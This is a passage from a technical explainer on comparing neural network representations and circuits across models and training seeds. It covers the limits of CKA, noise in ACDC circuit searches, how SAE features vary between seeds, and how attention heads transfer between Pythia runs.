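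Some evidence suggests that a rotation is often enough to align two models. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), Csiszárik and colleagues found in 2021 that a rotation fitted by Procrustes aligned the later layers of retrained image networks as accurately as a general linear map. It therefore makes sense to fit both and compare them on held-out data. If the rotation is as accurate, the two models probably differ mainly in their coordinates.

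### Where CKA misleads

Two more changes to the example show that CKA is only loosely related to a probe's success. The second model now starts as an exact copy of the first, without the rotation.

| Change to the copy | CKA with the original | The first model's noun probe, unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 1 | Fails |
| Multiply the second coordinate by 4 | 0.47 | Works |
| Set the second coordinate to 0 | 0.97 | Works, but nothing can read what that coordinate recorded |

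The last row is the most worrying for interpretability. CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so the first coordinate supplies 256 of the 272 in the original calculation, and removing the second barely changes the score. Ding and colleagues found in 2021 that removing low-variance directions in real networks also barely changes CKA, even when it makes probes much less accurate. A concept someone wants to monitor could easily lie in such a direction.

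A low CKA can be just as misleading. Sixteen copies of the second coordinate would also lower CKA to 0.47, because they change the dot products in the same way as multiplying that coordinate by 4. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can bring CKA arbitrarily close to zero for two models that compute the same function. It also shows that a high CKA implies a good fit by Procrustes (with rescaling) and by a regularised linear map. A high CKA is therefore a reason to expect that a map will capture most of the variance, but such a map may exist even when CKA is low.

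Much of the doubt about CKA goes back to Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They took one set of activations, made a copy, and moved part of the copy away from the rest. As the distance grows, the CKA between original and copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{d}$$

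Here $S$ is the smaller of the two parts, $\rho$ is its share of the points, $\bar{x}_S$ is its mean activation before the move, $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of all the activations, and $d$ estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use. If $S$ is a single point out of 10,000, the first factor is about 0.0001, so moving that point far enough can make two otherwise identical sets look unrelated.

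They also tried this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They took its activations for 10,000 images and moved those for one class in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could sort both sets with more than 90% accuracy.

Davari and colleagues then trained a network further to change the CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs. They made the first and last layers appear highly similar, while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%. In other runs, they made the grid of CKA values between layers form pictures of a Christmas tree and a sword. In one manipulated network they inspected, training had pushed some points from a single class far from the rest, much as in their theorem.

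Davari and colleagues say that they do not mean to discredit CKA, and that some of these changes do not arise in many applications. Nobody is likely to manipulate two seeds of Pythia in this way, but outliers do occur naturally. They cite Nguyen and colleagues, who traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, including Procrustes, and take particular care over downloaded models whose training is unknown.

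Small samples can also inflate CKA scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard estimate approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of samples, even for random matrices. For two sets of independent Gaussian noise with $D$ dimensions and $N$ samples, the expected score is roughly $D/(N+D)$. At Pythia-14M's width of 128, that is about 0.56 with 100 texts and 0.01 with 10,000. A corrected estimator removes this bias. For image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most forms of CKA became stable at around 10,000 images.

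### Stitching and comparing outputs

None of these measures tests whether the rest of the network can use the activations. *Model stitching* does. Researchers run the first $l$ layers of model A, convert the result with a fitted map $T$, and feed it into the layers of model B after layer $m$:

$$x\mapsto f_B^{>m}\bigl(T\,f_A^{\le l}(x)\bigr)$$

Researchers usually keep both models fixed, train only $T$, and compare the combined model's performance with that of the originals. Stitching does not detect differences that $T$ can correct or that B's later layers do not use. In the example, the copy without a second coordinate would stitch perfectly onto later layers that use only the first. The main risk is that $T$, if trained on the task, learns to do some of the task itself. Using a simple map helps, as does running a control in which A is untrained.

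Researchers can also ignore the internals and compare outputs. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over texts:

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose that after "Mrs" model A gives "Dursley" a probability of 0.9 and "Potter" 0.1, while model B gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence from A to B is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.8)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.2)$, or about 0.037. From B to A it is about 0.044, because KL divergence is not symmetric. Some researchers instead count how often the two models' top predictions differ, which would show no difference here because both models rank "Dursley" first.

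Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey that two models can produce nearly identical outputs even if their internals are dissimilar. If the outputs differ, however, the activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step explains the difference.

Nielsen and colleagues show that if two of the models they study give exactly the same probabilities, and the vectors of at least one of them span the whole space, then their final-layer activations are the same up to an invertible linear map. This guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same. In their construction, each token $y$ has a vector $g(y)$ of length $\rho$, and the activations for texts where $y$ is the likely next token cluster around it. A second model has the same clusters in a different order, so tokens that were neighbours in the first model may be far apart. As $\rho$ grows, both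 models give almost all the probability to the same token, and the divergence between their probabilities approaches zero. The activations don't change, however, and no linear map connects those of one model to those of the other. When Nielsen and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the models after the best linear alignment stayed at or below 0.001.

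KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely tokens, so it can be small for two language models that agree on the few plausible next words but differ widely on the thousands of implausible ones. Nielsen and colleagues propose another distance between outputs, based on log-probabilities, which does guarantee similar final activations when it is small enough. For activations with $M$ dimensions, it must be below $1/(2M)$, or about 0.004 for 128 dimensions. The image classifiers they trained were too far apart for the guarantee to apply.

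Those classifiers did show a milder version of the effect. In one training run the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between them was not small, at about 1.1. The example shows that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations, but not how often trained models with nearly equal outputs differ this much. The networks' final activations also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room for ten classes. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

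### Testing the measures themselves

Similarity measures are hard to rank without an independent standard of similarity. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built six such standards in *ReSi* and tested 24 measures against them, using 14 architectures for images, text and graphs. In one test, they trained some models on correct labels and others on random labels, then checked whether each measure rated models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. In another, they trained models on data with artificial clues that gave away the answer to varying degrees. In two others, they checked whether models with less similar activations also differed more in accuracy or in individual predictions.

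No measure did best on every test. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Even in language, it did well on some tests and badly on others. When BERT, an older language model, was fine-tuned to classify film reviews, CKA had a correlation of 0.96 with the distance between layers. But it scored only 0.38 out of 1 at separating models by how far they had learned to rely on the artificial clues. The best measures on that test, which compare which inputs are nearest neighbours in each model, scored 0.64. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains one way the two kinds of measure can disagree. Distorting all distances without changing their order leaves every input's neighbours the same but can change CKA.

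Small preprocessing choices also affected the results. Two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first rescale the activations to a standard size scored 0.49 and 0.86 at separating the same BERT models by how random their training labels were.

These results weakly favour CKA as a first choice for language models. All but one of the six tests used final-layer activations from classifiers (the exception compared layers within a model), whereas interpretability researchers mostly study the middle layers of models that predict text. None of the tests measured whether a probe or steering vector from one model works in another, so researchers have to check that by trying the tool itself.

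### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on what someone wants to do with the second model.

| Question | Measure | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Will a probe or steering vector work unchanged? | Run it on the second model, with no alignment | Those that don't affect this tool |
| Will it work after a change of coordinates? | Procrustes, then the converted tool | Rotations, reflections and reordered neurons |
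| Will it work after any linear conversion? | A learned linear map, scored on held-out data, then the converted tool | Any invertible linear change to the source model's activations |
| Can one model's later layers use the other's activations? | Stitching | Whatever the map corrects or the later layers don't use |
| Do the models arrange the same inputs in a similar way overall? | CKA with the corrected estimator, alongside a nearest-neighbour measure | For CKA, rotations, uniform scaling and, in practice, most low-variance directions |
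| Do the models behave alike? | KL divergence | Everything inside the models |

None of these measures can confirm a rediscovery, because two models could score highly on all of them and still use different heads or circuits to produce their activations. CKA can help with the search, for instance by suggesting which layer of Pythia-410M most resembles layer 4 of Pythia-14M, but someone still has to look for the noun-phrase heads there and test what they do.

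## How can a real difference between models be told from noise in the method?

A difference between two models' results is evidence that the models differ only if it is larger than the difference between repeated analyses of one model, which is often surprisingly large. Suppose researchers search for the noun-phrase circuit in Pythia-14M and in a fine-tuned version of it, and the two circuits share only half of their connections. If repeating the search on the original model would also produce a circuit that shares only half of its connections with the first, the result is no evidence that fine-tuning changed anything.

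### Searching the same model twice

ACDC finds circuits automatically. It treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An *edge* connects one component to a later one that uses its output. ACDC takes each edge in turn and replaces its signal with the one it would carry on a corrupted prompt that lacks the information needed for the task. If this changes the model's output by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the edge, and the remaining edges form the circuit.

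Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was copying, which induction heads usually perform. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, after which the model should predict the target. The conditions differed only in how often the words appeared in the training data. Four conditions each used one frequency band, and a control mixed the bands. They ran the search on three fresh sets of prompts for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

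Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. In Pythia-1.4B, overlap averaged 0.385 for two circuits from the same word-frequency band and 0.366 for two from different bands. In Pythia-70M the figures were 0.795 and 0.763. The gap was statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC keeps. But a researcher who ran one search per band in Pythia-1.4B would have seen overlaps of about 0.37 and could easily have reported separate circuits for rare and common words.

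The edges that differed between conditions were mostly unstable. In Pythia-70M, 87% of the edges specific to one condition appeared in only one of the three draws, whereas 82% of the edges shared by all five conditions appeared in all three. Some of this contrast is expected, because an edge that ACDC keeps in only one condition is probably close to the threshold.

The stronger evidence is that the circuits were interchangeable. A circuit found on one draw of prompts was 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate on another draw's prompts as on its own. In Pythia-1.4B, adding the edges specific to one band to the core shared by all conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the model has redundant pathways. ACDC tests edges one at a time, so if either of two edges is enough, a small difference in the prompts can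 determine which one is kept.

To check whether these tests can detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, with the first token indicating which to use. In six of the models, removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. In these models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, but it might miss subtler differences in ordinary language models.

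Two papers could also report a large difference between identical models because they score circuits differently. When scoring a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing edge of any component in it, including edges that the search deleted. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Repetition helps with random variation, but some disagreements would remain even with unlimited data. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data can single out one set of parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests in mechanistic interpretability can similarly single out one explanation.

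Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could check every candidate circuit. Many circuits reproduced the network's output perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that track its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found perfect implementations of both, each in several places.

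Two teams could therefore publish incompatible accounts of this one network that both pass the usual tests. If each team had studied a different network, they would probably have concluded that the networks work differently. If two networks fit the same algorithm, that is also weaker evidence than it seems that they work alike, because both may fit a rival algorithm too.

These are toy networks, and nobody can check every explanation of a language model. The results from Pythia suggest that the problem of multiple circuits persists in larger models, but they do not show that full-scale models also fit several incompatible algorithms. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic option of requiring only that an explanation make good predictions or let people control the model. On that view, researchers comparing two models should ask whether an explanation's predictions hold in both, but it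 need not be the only explanation of either.

### Training a dictionary twice

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add another source of variation because they are themselves trained networks with their own seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 32,768 features each on one feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

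Every SAE feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which writes it back. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Two larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared 30%.

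Many of the unshared features still had a clear meaning, so they can't all be dismissed as training failures. SAEs that use an older sparsity penalty (L1) shared more features across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of active features (TopK). Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

The 42% is a useful baseline for comparing models. If SAEs of the same design, trained on two different models, shared 40% of their features by the same standard, that would be about as much agreement as anyone could expect from SAEs trained on a single model. A shared SAE seed could instead make two language models look more alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that this contributed to another team's success in matching features between neighbouring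 layers.

Some of the disagreement between SAEs disappears when subspaces are compared instead of individual features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the unstable features tend to lie in low-dimensional regions of activation space that recur across seeds. For instance, two SAEs might describe the same plane with different pairs of directions, so that none of the individual directions match. Researchers who compare models feature by feature would count this as a difference, so it is worth comparing the subspaces as well.

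### Overlap that any task would produce

Noise in the method can make similar models look different, and a coarse method can hide real differences. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They scored every attention head and feed-forward block on each prompt and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the prompts.

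These circuits were consistent within a task. At the median, 88.6% of the components in a prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits for two different tasks also had an average overlap of 0.56, and removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. When Li and Subramani used a second scoring method, its circuits had an overlap of 0.23 with the first method's circuits for the same task.

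Much of the overlap comes from feed-forward blocks, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the first method's circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are feed-forward blocks. A circuit containing the top 10% of components has about 23, so any two circuits of that size made almost entirely of feed-forward blocks must overlap heavily.

Overlap between the circuits for different tasks weakens claims that two models share a circuit for a particular task. Suppose the addition circuit occupies the same components in a model and its fine-tuned version. If the circuit for science questions also occupies them, the match shows only that both models rely on the same general-purpose parts, not that they add in the same way. A better test is to compare the first model's addition circuit with the second model's circuits for all six tasks, and see whether its addition circuit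 is clearly the closest match.

Using smaller units does not solve the problem. When Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's circuit, so these circuits were specific to their tasks. However, only 3.9% of a prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. SAE features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons. Comparing neuron circuits between models would need many prompts, because the circuits for two prompts of the same task contain mostly different neurons.

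### A control that raised accuracy

Removing any part of a network may harm it, so researchers usually compare removing a circuit with removing random components. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) used this control for induction heads in Pythia-1B. On 2,000 artificial sequences, the intact model predicted the repeated token correctly 4.05% of the time. Removing the 11 heads with the most induction-like attention reduced this to zero. The control removed the same number of heads from each layer, chosen at random from the other heads in that layer.

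Accuracy rose to 36.05%, when it should have stayed near 4% or fallen slightly. Someone could have explained this by proposing, for example, that these layers contain heads that suppress induction. The same control in OLMo 1B, a model from another family, gave 0.90% against a baseline of 1.00%, so they might also have claimed a difference between the two families.

Xu then repeated the control with eight other random choices of heads. In Pythia-1B, the results averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu found no consistent mechanism behind the 36% in further experiments. In OLMo 1B, the eight results ranged from 0.75% to 1.95%. The two models may really differ in how much a random removal matters, but the first draw greatly exaggerated the typical effect in Pythia-1B.

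The choice of control also changes how important the circuit appears. Li and Subramani measure a circuit's importance by

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without control set}-\text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

For Pythia-1B, this is 8.9 with the original control, 2.0 with the average of the other eight controls, and 0.16 with the lowest of those eight. The circuit and the model are the same in all three cases.

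Xu recommends at least five random controls when the effect is large or unexpected, and considers one enough when the effect is small. This is a little too lenient, because a first control that happened to come out near 4% would have looked unremarkable and hidden this variation. Running several every time is safer, especially when comparing models.

### Designing a comparison

Researchers should repeat the whole analysis on each model, with fresh prompts and new seeds for anything they train. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches per model, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges that most searches find. This is expensive (their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours), but it makes it possible to subtract the noise. If $S_{AA}$ is the average similarity between separate analyses of model A, $S_{BB}$ the same for model B, and $S_{AB}$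 the average similarity between an analysis of A and one of B, the difference attributable to the models is roughly

$$\frac{S_{AA}+S_{BB}}{2}-S_{AB}$$

If it is close to zero, the analyses give no reason to think the models differ. If it is clearly positive, the models differ in some way the method detects, though not necessarily in mechanism. The frequency bands in Pythia-1.4B had a reliable gap of 0.019 by this measure even though their circuits were interchangeable.

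Random controls should have the same number and type of components as the circuit, in the same layers. Each model needs its own set of controls, because the spread can differ twentyfold between models, as it did between Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B. Circuits for unrelated tasks are needed as a second control, in addition to random components.

Comparisons between many models raise a statistical problem, because each model belongs to several pairs. Suppose researchers train three seeds of a small model and three of a large one, measure the similarity of all 15 pairs, and find that the six pairs within a size are all more similar than any of the nine between sizes. A rank test that treats the pairs as independent would put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 5,005. But the pairs aren't independent, since one unusual model affects five of them. A fair test shuffles the size labels among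 the models, not the pairs. There are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so the correct probability is 1 in 10, which is weak evidence.

Repeated analyses of the same model are not independent evidence about models in general either. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from five models and compared each circuit's size, as a share of the model's edges, with the proportion of its edges common to all conditions. The correlation was 0.96 when they pooled the models, but averaged 0.01 within each model. The pooled correlation reflected differences between five models, however many circuits they extracted from each. Similarly, a hundred more searches of the six models above would measure each pair more precisely, but there would still be only ten ways to divide the models into two equal groups. With five seeds of each size, there would be 126.

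## Do findings survive training again from another seed?

Findings should carry over to another seed more easily than to almost any other model trained from scratch. Many do, but not all, depending on what they claim. Types of attention head usually reappear, though sometimes in a different layer. The directions that a probe or sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses do not reappear in the same coordinates.

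### How well attention heads match

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 small transformers in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these vary the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), the presence of feed-forward blocks, and the choice between two optimisers. Each was trained in 50 runs of 2 billion tokens each. The other two are 12-layer models in the style of GPT-2 small, one per optimiser, each trained in 5 runs of 9 billion tokens.

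They compared heads by their attention patterns, which do not depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. On each prompt, a head produces a table of how much every token attends to itself and to each earlier token. They flattened the table into a vector $A_h(p)$ for head $h$ and prompt $p$, and scored the stability of a head in model $m$ as

$$S_h^{(m)}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\bigl(A_h^{m}(p),\,A_{h'}^{n}(p)\bigr)$$

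Here $N$ is the number of training runs, $P$ is a set of 100 prompts, and $h'$ runs over the heads in the same layer of model $n$. Taking the best match avoids relying on head numbers, which are arbitrary.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again towards the last layer. In all the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Letting a head match heads in any layer of the other model raised the scores only slightly. Most of the best matches were still at a similar depth, although heads in the middle layers more often matched heads in a neighbouring layer.

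A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score, which Bali and colleagues do not report. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine cannot fall below zero, and heads that do quite different things can score well above it. Suppose one head attends only to the previous token (the first token has to attend to itself) and another spreads its attention equally over all the tokens so far. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their cosine is

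$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n}{n}}$$

Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply when they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and they concluded that longer prompts bring out more variation between seeds. Part of the fall may be arithmetic, because the calculated value is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50.

The dip in the middle layers is similarly hard to interpret. Within a single model, heads in the early and late layers resembled one another, while those in the middle were the most distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer are nearly alike, each will have a good match in any other run, even if no head there corresponds to it specifically. A fairer test would check whether a head's best match in another run is closer than its best match among the other heads in its own layer. Whatever the cause, someone who finds an interesting head in the middle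 of a model is less likely to find a close match in another seed.

### The optimiser matters

The two optimisers were Adam and AdamW. The AdamW runs used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Bali and colleagues tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, although the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 across the 8- and 12-layer configurations.

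AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward blocks. It made little difference in shallower models with feed-forward blocks. The models predicted text about equally well with either optimiser. The evidence is stronger for the 8-layer models, because the 12-layer AdamW models also used twice the learning rate and had only five runs. If the effect is general, two training recipes can produce equally good models whose heads differ in how reproducible they are.

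Bali and colleagues also switched off each head in turn and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They report that, in later layers, switching off unstable heads tended to do more harm than switching off stable ones. If this holds, the heads most worth explaining would be the hardest to find again. This is weak evidence, though, because the correlations were small and noisy, and each comes from the 8 to 16 heads in one layer of one model.

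They found the residual stream more stable than the heads that write to it. However, they scored the stream with CKA and the heads with a match score. CKA ignores rotations and is barely affected by low-variance directions, so the two scores are not on the same scale. For example, a CKA of 0.9 for the stream and a match score of 0.7 for the heads would not show that the stream is more stable.

### The same job in a different layer

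Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, ran a study much like the imaginary one of noun-phrase heads. They looked for heads in Pythia-14M that help with ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how much each head attends from the noun to the modifier, and how well the distance between the model's two vectors for "lamb" predicts people's ratings of how related the two meanings are.

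In the original Pythia-14M, two attention heads in layer 3 began attending to the modifier around when the model began to separate the meanings. Disabling those heads harmed this ability more than disabling two other heads in the same layer did.

They then repeated the search in nine other seeds, at all 154 checkpoints of each. In every seed, the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, or roughly 2 to 4 billion tokens. But the head that attended most to the modifier was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Trott found the same contrast between consistent timing and varying layer for previous-token heads. These seeds differ in data order as well as in initial weights, so either could explain why the layer varies.

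It is less certain that the heads in different seeds do the same job. The modifier always came directly before the noun, so a plain previous-token head would also score highly. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the original model by inserting a phrase between the modifier and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two heads still attended to "friendly", but the other mostly switched to "of". They did not repeat this check, or the experiment that disabled heads, on the other seeds. The results support a claim about when and where strong attention to the modifier appears, but not yet that the same mechanism produces it across seeds.

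A simpler task gives clearer evidence that the layer can change. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer on sequences of nested brackets. After "([{", the only closing bracket allowed is "}", so the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. In most runs, the second layer's head did this, placing at least about 98% of its attention on the right bracket. When they blocked that single link in four models trained on harder versions of the task, accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random link lowered it by about 1 point.

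The model trained from one further seed reached similar accuracy, but with a specialised head in the first layer. Each layer has only one head, so this difference can't come from how the heads are numbered. Sharma and colleagues describe it as a qualitatively different circuit and leave open why it arose.

They saw a partial version of the same thing in a subject-verb agreement task. In three of four seeds, blocking the second layer's link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth seed also carried some of the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both links. In their main text, they call the bracket mechanism stable across seeds, which is true of most runs. But an engineer who found the second layer's link essential in one seed could block it in another and find that the model still worked.

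### Do the seeds make the same predictions?

Models trained from different seeds also behave somewhat differently, which makes differences in their mechanisms less surprising. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared Pythia models trained from five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured the average KL divergence between the seeds' predictions on 4,662 tokens of text.

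The seeds grew more alike, then less alike, then more alike again. Until about step 16, every model gave all tokens roughly equal probability. By step 256 the seeds were much more similar, because all had learned how common each token is but still largely ignored context. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context in different ways. After that they slowly converged again, at about the time when in-context learning improved. The larger models converged faster in this last phase, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun.

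All the models kept getting better at predicting text, even while they were temporarily growing less alike. The heads that Rivière and Trott studied formed during this period. Fehlauer and colleagues caution that the learning rate was still rising in the early phases, which may have affected the pattern.

Models trained from different seeds gave similar predictions for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of", but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, their predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start. A mechanism for handling common grammatical words may therefore be more likely to recur across seeds than one for rare nouns, although Fehlauer and colleagues measured only outputs and did not test this.

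Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the models from extra seeds, found that training was generally very consistent across their fifty PolyPythias runs, but they also identified a few outliers. Someone who studies only one run can't tell whether it is an outlier.

### One rotation between seeds?

Even if models trained from two seeds have the same kinds of head, the heads may write their results in unrelated directions. In the single-author preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that this is most of the difference between seeds. On this view, the two models compute the same function, and their residual streams differ by what amounts to a random rotation.

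McCann trained SAEs on nine seeds of Pythia-70M and applied one seed's SAE to the activations of the others. McCann measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Without adjustment, the average score ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 across layers and was negative from the end of the third layer onwards. McCann then used Procrustes to fit one rotation per layer for each pair of models. Applying the same SAE to the rotated activations gave scores between 0.85 and 0.99.

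An SAE reused unchanged on another seed fails, but a map between the seeds largely restores its reconstruction. Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features match, though, because an SAE can also reconstruct noise that contains none of the model's features. McCann ran the same experiment on much smaller transformers trained on brackets. There, an SAE's reconstruction score was between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and between 0.976 and 0.990 on rotated activations from another seed.

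A better test is whether each SAE feature responds to the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation between a feature's responses in the two models was at most 0.08 without the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it, depending on the layer. With the rotation, between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation clearly helps, but correlations this low are hard to reconcile with McCann's description of the remaining difference as small.

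### A puzzle about the dictionaries

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each seed and compared their decoder vectors, the directions that the features write, without rotating them. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a feature in the other SAE, and the best matches averaged between 0.91 and 0.93.

This does not fit with a random rotation. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.04. An SAE eight times as wide as the residual stream has 4,096 features, so the best of 4,096 chance matches would have a cosine of about 0.16. If the two models differ by a random rotation, their features should match no better than this until someone undoes the rotation.

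McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But a rotation of the residual stream would rotate both the direction a feature reads and the direction it writes, so it can't change one without the other.

A more likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights. Their decoder vectors would then begin in identical positions and could still be close together after training, whatever the two language models had learned. McCann does not state how the SAEs were initialised, and used only about 65,000 tokens to train and evaluate them, which may have left many vectors near their starting points. This explanation also fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 42% of their features. Their standard for counting a feature as shared was stricter, but it would still be odd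 for SAEs from different models to agree almost completely.

Retraining the SAEs from different seeds would test this explanation. If it is right, the average best match should fall to around 0.16 without the rotation, and the rotation should raise it for any features the models share.

### Is the difference really a random rotation?

The cosine puzzle does not undermine the rotation that McCann fitted, because that calculation uses the activations and not the SAEs. For a rotation $R$ in $d$ dimensions,

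$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2 = 2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so the distance should be about $\sqrt{2\times512}=32$. McCann measured an average of 31.99. The eigenvalues of the fitted rotations were also spread around the unit circle like those of random rotations.

These results show that the two sets of coordinates are very different, but they don't prove that the rotation is random. A matrix that shifted every coordinate by one place would pass both tests, since its trace is zero and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced. McCann ruled out a simple reordering like this with a separate check, but other structured rotations remain possible. Anyone who wants to reuse a probe has to fit a map whether or not the rotation is random.

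The evidence suggests that models trained from different seeds differ by more than a rotation. A rotated copy would give exactly the same outputs as the original, but Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia models trained from different seeds give different outputs. McCann's bracket models also differed in their mechanisms. McCann aligned the weights of two seeds as closely as possible, then removed each of ten components in turn. The effects in one seed correlated with those in the other at between 0.52 and 0.69, whereas the correlation for rotated copies would have been 1.

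McCann claims in the abstract that the rotation also transfers steering vectors, but applied them without it in the reported experiments. Three vectors from one Pythia-70M seed, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, changed the other seeds' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but measured it with KL divergence, which gives the size of a change and not its direction. The larger changes are a good reason not to reuse the vectors unchanged, but they do not show that the vectors had the opposite effect in the other seeds.

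### What to expect from another seed

How far a finding survives depends on what it claims and on how someone tries to carry it over.

| Claim about one seed | What to expect in another | Sense of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The model has heads with a certain attention pattern | Usually holds, with looser matches in the middle layers | Rediscovery |
| The heads form at a certain point in training | Held in all nine extra seeds of Pythia-14M | Rediscovery |
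| The heads are in a certain layer | Roughly holds, but the layer can shift by one | Rediscovery |
| Blocking a certain attention link disables the model | Usually holds in small models, with exceptions | Rediscovery |
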